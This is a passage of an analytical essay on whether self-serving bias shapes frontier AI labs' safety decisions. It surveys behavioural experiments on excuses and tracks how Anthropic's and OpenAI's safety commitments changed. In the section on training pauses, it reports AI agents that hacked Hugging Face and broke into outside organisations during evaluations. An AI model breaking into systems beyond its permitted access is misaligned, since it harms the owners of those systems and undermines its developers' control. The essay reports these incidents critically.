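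People can also use risk as an excuse. Christine Exley found in 2015 that people marked down a risky donation to charity more when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a certain donation. The markdown was about ten percentage points in her study and about five in the Pittsburgh replication. In her study, even a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing was enough to produce a markdown. When Jared Kaplan says that stopping would not help anyone, he is comparing an uncertain benefit to the world with a certain cost to his company. He may be right about the benefit, but people tend to undervalue such benefits when they would have to give up money for them.

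Ahumada and colleagues then checked whether the volunteers who used one excuse also used the others, and found no sign of it. Their samples were small, and they acknowledge that people may limit how many excuses they use in front of the same experimenter. But if the result is right, there may be no excuse-prone type of person for a company to avoid hiring, and a leader who is scrupulous about money could still deceive himself about risk.

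### If I don't do it, someone else will

To study the replacement excuse, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to let a mouse die. Each volunteer saw a film of how the mice would die. The mice were healthy, but the laboratory that had bred them for research no longer needed them. The volunteers learned only afterwards that the laboratory would have gassed all the mice without the experiment, which saved many of them.

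Falk and Szech (2017, working-paper version) gave 252 volunteers a choice between receiving €10 and saving mice. Of these, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person in a group did so, all eight of the group's mice died. This happened in every group. Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, although a deciding choice in a group would have killed eight mice instead of one. The less likely people thought it was that their own choice would matter, the more likely they were to take the money.

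If only results matter, these volunteers were mostly reasoning correctly. If a third of people would take the money, the chance that all seven of the others refuse is about 6%, so a refusal will almost always cost €10 and save nothing. Their beliefs were not noticeably biased, either. In a similar experiment, Falk and Szech paid outsiders to predict the results, and the outsiders' beliefs were much like the participants'. The volunteers' excuse was accurate partly because they acted on it. Similarly, an AI developer's claim that somebody else will build the technology may be true because the other developers are all saying it too.

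In that similar experiment, volunteers chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In one version, group members chose in turn, knowing what those before them had done. Once someone had taken the money, which ruled out the donation, hardly anyone after them chose to give. The first person to choose gave about as often as people deciding alone. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the experiment, only the people in groups became more selfish. Like the later choosers, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could point to someone who had acted before them. Altman's 2015 email named Google, and Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI.

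Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people do not rely on the excuse "someone else would have done it" where a strong social norm already condemns the act, a result Ging-Jehli and colleagues report in passing. Where no such norm existed, Bartling and Özdemir's volunteers were more willing to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise do so. The lack of an agreed rule against building frontier AI therefore matters more than it seemed to as a point of philosophy. People who would be ashamed to excuse a broken promise this way can use the same excuse for training a model without embarrassment. A shared norm against reckless building might weaken the excuse even among people who don't accept the arguments for the norm.

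Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, designed a survey experiment to isolate how the excuse that somebody else would have bought the product affects choices that trade private gain against carbon emissions.

### Whether intelligence or training protects

Frontier labs employ very clever people, many of whom have read a great deal about bias. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues once reported that cleverness could make bias worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the numbers supposedly came from a skin cream trial, people who were good with numbers read them better. When the same numbers supposedly concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns, the people who were best with numbers did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the political camps was widest among them.

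This result became a popular warning that smart people are better at fooling themselves. Emil Persson and colleagues later repeated the study with a preregistered plan and did not find that skill with numbers strengthened the bias. So critics of the labs should not claim that brilliant people are especially prone to motivated reasoning, though neither study suggests that brilliant people are immune.

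Training in ethics does not seem to offer much protection either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles, such as whether to kill one person to save five, in varying order. The order influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as it influenced other people's, and specialists in ethics did no better. In a later study, asking philosophers to reflect before answering did not help. These philosophers had nothing to gain from any answer, so the studies show that irrelevant factors can sway experts' moral judgement, but not that experts judge in their own favour.

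Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele ran a better test with experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers draw lots to decide who argues which side. After preparing their case, the debaters judged the facts to be more favourable to the side they had drawn and became more confident in it, even though people who have to argue either side at short notice ought to be good at seeing both. Neither an hour of hearing the other team's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed this bias. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies. All the findings held when Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the data in several different ways, though a reanalysis can't show that another set of debaters would behave the same way.

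Amodei and Altman were not assigned a side by lot, as student debaters are, but arguing one side in public is part of their job. Someone who has spent years explaining to employees, investors and legislators why his company must be at the frontier has had much more practice at persuading himself than a student who defends a motion for an hour.

### Power

Yudkowsky's story about the revolutionary requires power to change the person who holds it. Psychologists have published many experiments on whether it does, but readers should be careful with them. In one of the most famous, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that "power posing", or holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes, raised people's testosterone and made them more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found that the postures made them feel more powerful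 but didn't change their hormones or their gambling. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect. Journals have also retracted dozens of papers by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who admitted inventing data and whose collaborations included research on power.

The same version of the token game has now produced a plainer result three times. Allocators who could take more tokens did so, by about five in Argentina, nearly four in Switzerland and nearly three in Pittsburgh. Their power was only a bigger opportunity to take tokens, and it lasted a few minutes. The result fits the ordinary view that people with more chances to help themselves do so more often. It doesn't show that running a powerful company for a decade gradually worsens a person's judgement. Historians and biographers may have better evidence about that than psychologists do.

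### From volunteers to executives

The bias could be smaller or larger in a few executives deciding over months whether to train a model than in students with €10 at stake. It could be smaller because executives have time to examine their reasoning, and staff, lawyers and hostile journalists who may challenge it. The lawsuit studies suggest that setting out the weaknesses of one's own case can remove much of the bias. It could be larger because executives have far more to lose. No experiment shows how a stake of a hundred million dollars affects people, because researchers can't ethically give a volunteer one.

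The hardest difference to correct for may be that a lab cannot check its central beliefs, which concern what its rivals would have done without it. In the token games, the researchers knew how many partners had taken the bribe, they paid people for guessing correctly, and everyone could have learned the answer within the hour. Nobody will pay an executive for being right about his rivals, and he will never find out if he was wrong. The experiments also suggest that people form convenient beliefs more readily when the facts are ambiguous. The bias in the lawsuit came from weighing arguments. In Pittsburgh, the two groups of allocators barely differed in their guesses about partners in general, perhaps because the instructions were clearer, though they still differed about their own partners. A rival's private intentions are more ambiguous than the facts in either experiment.

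There is a difference in the labs' favour as well. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so they could attribute a gap between two groups of volunteers to the role. Many people joined Anthropic because they already distrusted OpenAI, where some of them had worked, so their distrust may have led to their job rather than resulted from it. The experiments also measure averages. A group's average guess can shift by fourteen points because everyone shifts a little or because a few people shift a lot, so none of these studies can show whether Amodei in particular has deceived himself.

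No published experiment seems to have tested people who build AI, but one would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask staff at several labs to make predictions about their rivals that can soon be checked, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report on time or delay a model after a bad test result. They could put the same questions to paid forecasters with no stake in any lab, as Ging-Jehli and colleagues did with their outsiders, and score both groups against what happened. If Anthropic's staff consistently expected OpenAI to behave worse than the forecasters expected, and worse than it then did, the critics would have evidence of a kind they now lack. If the staff's predictions matched the forecasters', the labs could say that their staff see rivals clearly, at least on questions with checkable answers.

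## What the labs did with their safety commitments

Nobody has run that test, but there is a record of what the labs did when a safety commitment became hard to keep. If bias drives their reasoning, we would expect them to abandon commitments whenever keeping them is a disadvantage, and to give a new reason each time. If the race really leaves them no choice, we would expect them to abandon commitments only when rivals fail to match them, and to make real sacrifices for safety in other cases.

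Both explanations could be true of one company, since a lab with dangerous rivals may still exaggerate what they force it to do. But they imply different behavior. A company that drops a safeguard because of its rivals has good reason to say so publicly, since the admission supports its calls for rules that would bind everyone, while a company that drops one for its own convenience would prefer to keep the change quiet.

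### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the training and release of stronger models to safeguards. It sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, based on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs, and described the security and testing each level needed. Anthropic promised that if its models improved faster than it could put those safeguards in place, it would pause until it caught up. The promise had no exception for ordinary commercial competition, only for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

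Anthropic then gradually loosened the policy. The first version included a promise to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling" by managing the company's finances so that it could afford one. Later versions dropped the promise, and a critic who compared them found no mention of the removal in Anthropic's announcements or lists of changes. Anthropic has since made deals for $500 billion of computing power, which would make a six-month pause much harder than if it had kept money in reserve and avoided long contracts. If it now says that it can't afford a long pause, that may be true, but it would be partly a result of the company's own decisions.

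Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before it trained its first third-level model. It dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in the list of changes to a later version of its policy. In May 2025, a week before it released the first model to need third-level protection, it stopped requiring that protection to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought this might be a significant reduction in security.

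Anthropic doesn't seem to have cited rivals as a reason for any of these smaller changes, and it made two of them quietly. That is some evidence of bias, and the May change is the strongest evidence because it came just as the rule was about to apply for the first time. But anyone who writes detailed rules for AI systems that don't exist yet will get some of them wrong. Anthropic said in 2024 that applying the policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

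Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic would now delay its work only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan explained that stopping would not help anyone, which is the kind of reason the necessity account predicts. But Anthropic's rivals were also pressing ahead in September 2023, when it promised to stop regardless of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its main rivals, had since published similar policies, so on paper they had moved closer to Anthropic's position. Governments had not turned such policies into the strict law that Anthropic says it hoped for, and the models had become far more capable, so the promise was more likely to require an actual pause.

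Amodei later defended the change on other grounds. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he told Nathan Calvin in an October 2026 reply that Anthropic needed flexibility. That is a good reason to revise a rule that fits badly, but it is equally a reason to loosen one that works as intended. Amodei also cited flexibility to defend Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Calvin complained that this framework is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. A company might sensibly avoid promising a regulator more than the law requires, but this means Anthropic can withdraw any promise that goes beyond the legal minimum.

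In June 2026 an Anthropic report proposed a different kind of pause. As Tech Trenches describes it, the company would stop only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. This commitment fits the necessity account, and it requires nothing of Anthropic as long as one competitor refuses.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only his first reason depends on a rival. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone relevant joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, as Mowshowitz presumes,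 then Anthropic is staying in the race for reasons other than its rivals.

The promise to stop has also become harder to check. In 2023 it depended on comparing a model's test results with the safeguards in place, which outsiders could partly do. It now depends on a belief held by the people with the most to lose by changing it. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks that Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would notice if it couldn't. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though safety might be out of reach until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Under that rule, the people who expect to keep control need evidence that they can, but in July 2025 Amodei said that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that there would be no way to control the technology.

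### Staying just behind the leaders

Several people who spoke to Amodei in Anthropic's early years came away believing that the company would not push the frontier. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed it with Amodei in October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would build models at or near the frontier for research but release only the second-best, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up.

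For a while Anthropic avoided advancing the frontier, at some disadvantage to itself. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier, and its later models have routinely done the same.

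When somebody raised this with Anthropic employees at a social event, some answered that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment but was more like "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". The person who told the story suggested that Moskovitz and Branwen might have read too much into a loose remark, or that Amodei might have changed his mind, phrased things vaguely to reassure an investor, lied, or confused himself. Nobody outside those conversations can tell which, and memories of private talks are weak evidence for a promise. Anthropic never published such a commitment, so its conduct here is less damaging than what it did with the RSP.

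The change is still a problem for the necessity account. Amodei grants in his November essay that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore have kept releasing second-best models and still had some of the good influence it wanted. It chose to have more influence even though that meant speeding up the field more. That may have been the right choice, but its rivals did not force Anthropic to make it.

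### OpenAI's two clauses

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

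This commitment would end a race between two careful developers, because the one behind would help the one ahead. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned, who is ahead and how close success is. Its Charter therefore gives its leaders the same incentive to think badly of a rival that Zarkesh saw at Anthropic. If they concluded that Anthropic was careful and about to succeed first, they would have to shut down their own effort.

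OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. It may have come closest to combining with one in November 2023, when its board, which had just dismissed Altman, reportedly proposed a merger to Anthropic and Amodei declined. Perhaps no rival has ever qualified. In 2026 neither company was clearly ahead for long, and it is hard to establish a better-than-even chance of success when people can't agree on what would count as success. But if superintelligence could be as close as Mowshowitz thinks, somebody at OpenAI should be asking now whether the clause applies.

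The other clause is in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP. The first version, from December 2023, made no allowance for what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

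OpenAI's clause turns the worse-actor argument into a company rule. It is more honest than a promise the company would quietly break, and critics could object because the company would have to acknowledge the change publicly. But it also gives the least careful company a lot of power over the others. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 10, 9 and 8 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. If the other three have clauses like OpenAI's, all of them may go down to 4 and remain more protective than the fourth. Each would have to judge that its own change added little to the overall risk, and each might be right, because the fourth lab's model is already available. Together they would have removed most of the industry's protection, just as Glover's bandits together take the villagers' whole lunch when each takes only one bean from each villager.

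| Commitment | First form | What became of it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses if safeguards fall behind | Regardless of rivals, except in an extreme emergency (2023) | A delay only if it has a significant lead (2026) | Stopping alone would help nobody; later, flexibility |
| Anthropic keeps its finances ready for a pause | In the first RSP (2023) | Missing from later versions | None that critics could find |
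| Anthropic stays behind the frontier | Private assurances, by others' accounts (2022) | A model that advanced the frontier (2024) | It was never a commitment |
| OpenAI assists a careful rival that is close to success | In the Charter (2018) | Never publicly applied | None |
| OpenAI keeps its safeguards on high-risk models | No exception for rivals' conduct (2023) | May adjust them if a rival releases without comparable ones (2025) | Rivals' conduct |

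Rivals' conduct explains the first and last rows reasonably well, but it doesn't explain the second at all. If the necessity account were right, we would expect a company to save up for a pause even while hoping never to need one.

### Restraint with a price

The same companies have also held models back. In February 2026, Anthropic had Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It first offered them only to selected partners, so that the partners could repair their systems before such tools became common. Amodei says that Anthropic waited to make the models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

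Anthropic's execution was less impressive. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported that Anthropic shut down access to its newly released models in mid-June, after the Trump administration put export controls on them. He thought the original caution was probably something between marketing hype and an appropriate response to the risk. Four months is a long time to withhold a product from paying customers just to advertise it, even though a rumour that a product is too dangerous to sell makes people want it.

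A company also sacrifices less than it seems to by holding back a release, because it can keep using the model internally. Anthropic says its models write more than 80% of the code it ships. A lab that withholds its best model loses sales, but it doesn't have to slow its work on the next one. If the danger comes from the race to build stronger systems, delaying training is a better test of a company's sincerity than delaying a release.

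OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the hack during an evaluation. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced temporary slowdowns at the end of August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI paused again in September and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on the 28th. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company cited the need to balance the model's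 capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Most of these pauses followed an embarrassing incident, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and reputation might also stop work after its software broke into someone else's computers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of real restraint, because the company acted before the public had the model and gave up a planned launch. These decisions also show that a leading lab can stop for a few weeks and remain one, which makes it harder to claim that any pause would be fatal.

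Anthropic then moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and security. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails the same day (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

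UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research runs continued during the delay, so Anthropic will recover part of the lost time. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six lost weeks could set the company back by as much as twelve would have in 2025.

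The most detailed attack on the delay is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blogger points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing for the share sale. Its products came out on schedule, including two new models ten days before the shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the October filing better evidence for the delay than the November essay.

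The delay's effect on Anthropic is less clear. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see it as a disaster, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an insider would probably expose a fake pause. A third, defending Anthropic, said that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival. The necessity account predicts this sort of timing, since a lab that feels forced to race should slow down when its rivals do.

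Another new rule fits that account even better. For fourteen days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. A lab that really feared being overtaken might act this way, accepting the delay it could manage alone and asking for a longer one that also bound its competitors. A lab that wanted credit for caution while giving up as little as possible might do the same, and only a wait longer than the lab could comfortably bear would distinguish the two. The rule also exempts alignment and safety work, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research.

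### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Amodei thought his list of sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's nine complaints. But adding up the items doesn't settle the question, because an act is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other.

The table compares some items from both lists by whether each explanation would lead one to expect them.

| Act | Expected if self-interest bends its judgement | Expected if only the race forces compromises |
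|---|---|---|
| Custom chips, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on AI research by AI | Yes | Yes |
| A letter to Congress that played down its models' hacking | Yes | No |
| A draft bill that set a very high bar for government intervention | Yes | No |
| Support for limits on selling chips to China | Yes | Yes |
| Filters on biology questions that lose customers to rivals | No | Yes |
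| Mythos held back for four months | No | Yes |

Calvin's first four items, which Amodei called ordinary business, are weak evidence either way, but the letter to Congress is more informative. After Claude had broken into outside organisations, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. No competitor could have forced it to choose the more comforting explanation of its own failure. A single letter may simply have been a mistake, as Amodei suggests, but this mistake favoured the company.

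The draft bill looks worse, because by Soares's standard a company that races out of necessity should be asking for a strong law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, went to a few congressional offices, and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Some ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates a perfect bill, but took the draft to mean that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he found unacceptable. Amodei's principles in November were much stronger. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a floor that states are free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Anthropic thus moved towards the position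 expected of a company that races out of necessity, though only after a public row.

The best item on Amodei's list is about biology. Anthropic got worrying results when it tested whether its models could help people make biological weapons, and it set its filters to let almost nothing dangerous through. The filters also block many innocent questions. Biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and Amodei says that competitors use this to sell their more permissive models. A lab prone to convenient reasoning could have loosened the filters on the grounds that customers would otherwise go to a less careful company and the world would be no safer. OpenAI's 2025 clause would let it consider that sort of argument. Anthropic kept its filters despite months of competitive pressure.

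Anthropic's support for limits on selling chips to China annoyed partners it depends on, but those limits hold back Chinese competitors, so they would also suit a selfish company. Its position on SB 53 is stronger evidence in Amodei's favour. He says Anthropic argued for a tougher version than California passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous for the company.

Anthropic's response to an earlier California bill is evidence on the other side. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before any catastrophe. Anthropic wanted penalties mainly after actual harm, reasonably arguing that the field was too young to have settled best practices. But Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that models should have to pass tests before release. In 2025 he wrote that laws should focus narrowly on transparency,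 and by June 2026 he wanted the government to have the power to block releases. His demands shrank when legislators were close to acting on them and grew again as public concern rose. One critic counted nine changes that Anthropic had requested to SB 1047 and found that it got five fully and three in part, yet still did not formally endorse the bill. The same critic acknowledged that the other AI companies had mostly behaved much worse.

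### The critics' readings and the replies

Two long online critiques draw the harshest conclusions from this record. One argues that Anthropic's leaders have misled employees and investors, that the company weakens its commitments whenever they would constrain it, and that people should treat it as an ordinary frontier lab. It also objects to secret agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic began removing them in 2024, after OpenAI faced a scandal over similar ones. One of Anthropic's founders said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some past agreements had been unclear. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, replied that his had been very explicit, though the company had since released him from it. Competition between labs hardly explains these agreements, though it can explain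 a faster training schedule.

The other critique traces the pattern back to before Anthropic existed. It relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who describes Amodei arguing at OpenAI in 2019 for a language model that would use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer. In her account, he wanted OpenAI to extend its lead by scaling up its models as fast as possible, but not to release them immediately. The critique concludes that he and his colleagues sped up AI so much, first at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor, that no later good work could make up for it.

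If Hao is right, Amodei's case for bigger models has rested on a different reason at each stage. In 2019 the reason was OpenAI's lead. In Anthropic's early years it was that safety research needs large models, and by 2026 it was influence over the industry and keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. This is the closest thing in the record to the pattern bias would produce, in which new reasons keep appearing for the same conclusion. The pattern also fits Amodei having been right throughout while circumstances changed, since several good reasons can support the same course of action. OpenAI's lead was a real consideration in 2019 but stopped supporting his case after he left.

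A commenter on the second critique pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares after the first round, rather than investing in that round as the critique said. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 thought many of the critique's factual claims were wrong, called it one-sided, and said that in his experience Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He had detailed knowledge that he couldn't share, so readers can't weigh it.

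He also mentioned that before joining, and again whenever new policies came up, he had written down the events that would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP or misleading the public about it. He had also committed not to count his pay, or the donations he had pledged, as reasons to stay. He was doing privately what Yudkowsky advises, which is to set a rule before the temptation arrives. Another commenter asked why version 3.0 of the RSP had not crossed one of these lines. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to amend it, but the commenter couldn't see what would count as a violation if the company could remove any promise that became too burdensome.

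One of Anthropic's first investors also answered the critics. He accepted that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. But he disagreed that AI would have come much later without him, because well-known founders raise money easily and Anthropic would have found other investors. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

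## Whether a worse developer would win if a careful one stopped

The investor who answered Anthropic's critics thought that other people's money would have replaced his. The labs make the same kind of counterfactual claim when they say that a worse developer would win if a careful one stopped. Checking this claim requires knowing who the worse developer is, how far behind it is, whether it would slow down too, and whether the careful lab's lead is long enough to be useful.

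### Who would take the lead

The rival that developers fear has changed. Altman feared Google in 2015, and Anthropic's founders feared OpenAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pointed to governments instead. He wrote that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

If Anthropic alone stopped, China probably wouldn't take the lead. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, that other companies will find it hard to catch up, and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its position by slowing down. If so, OpenAI would take the lead instead. The danger from China is then a good reason for the United States not to give up advanced AI, but a much weaker reason for Anthropic to stay in the race. It would be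 a stronger reason if all the American labs were about to stop together.

Amodei wrote in November that by "race to the top" he doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. But in the same essay he says one reason not to pause is the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first, so his case against pausing still depends partly on a rival.

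*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, defines an actor as racing if the aim of reaching AGI first is the main driver of its decisions about AI. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Anthropic fits half of this description. It supports limits on selling chips to China, which slow a competitor, but it has also delayed its own training. The paper lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, and the last is that somebody else is racing or soon will be. That assumption can make itself true, because each side can take the other's preparations as evidence that it is racing.

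It also matters how the other developer is worse. It might be careless and lose control of its system, or it might keep control and use the system to oppress people. The builder's intentions matter a great deal if superintelligence is easy to control, but they make little difference if it is very hard to control, and then beating a dictator to it achieves little. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique posted on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic's approach might be the best one available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. So the developers' fear of authoritarian states is a stronger reason to race if their warnings about losing control are wrong.

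### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Both estimates are old for this industry, but they roughly agree with Amodei's more recent figure of six to twelve months at most.

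Anthropic thinks democracies' lead over China could grow. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), a blog, the company said in May that Chinese labs have excellent researchers, plenty of energy and plenty of data, but not enough advanced chips. Smuggling, data centres abroad and the distillation of American models are reducing that handicap. If the United States acts quickly against all three, Anthropic believes democracies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which would give them time to set rules and more leverage in talks with Chinese experts about safety. This is a forecast of what would happen if Washington adopted Anthropic's policies, so it's weaker evidence than a measurement.

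Epoch's seven-month figure also doesn't mean that Chinese labs would reach today's American frontier in seven months and then continue at the same speed. They have been following American labs that were themselves advancing, and copying is easier than discovering. If every American lab stopped, Chinese developers would lose the models they distil from and much of the research they build on. Mowshowitz makes a similar point. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further by itself. The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, which makes its own discoveries.

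The gap between the two American leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, is much smaller, and the lead has changed hands. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, above all in AI agents that write software, while OpenAI seemed to stumble. OpenAI had looked just as dominant after it released ChatGPT. After these reversals, nobody should be confident about which company will lead when the decisive systems arrive.

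### What a lead could buy

Scott Alexander's Plan C requires the careful companies to have a lead they can use for safety work at the end. CA23 reads Anthropic as following a similar plan, based on its actions rather than its statements. On this reading, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, stop there to "burn its lead" on alignment research, and then let AI improve itself from there. Finally, it would gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that leaves the world safe from anyone else's dangerous AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than one month.

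This is one critic's judgement, though CA23 also says in the same post that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A lead of under a month is plausible given how often first place has changed hands, and even Amodei speaks of a gap of only a few months between American companies.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks a lead of this size would not be enough. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping with the research. Since America is nowhere near many years ahead of China, he concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement. To him, Amodei seems to hope that slowing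 down within America will be enough.

The answer depends mainly on how much time is required, which nobody knows. If it is three months, Anthropic's lead over China is long enough to use, but its lead over OpenAI isn't. If OpenAI agreed to stop at the same point, the lead that mattered would be the one both companies have over the next developer, which might be six months or more, instead of Anthropic's few weeks over OpenAI. An agreement with the nearest rival could therefore lengthen the usable lead by more than years of trying to outrun it. Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI, which Zarkesh complains about, therefore has a practical drawback, because a company will find this agreement hardest to imagine when it thinks its nearest rival is the worse actor.

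### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects the care that developers take. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that safety takes effort, which slows a team down. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

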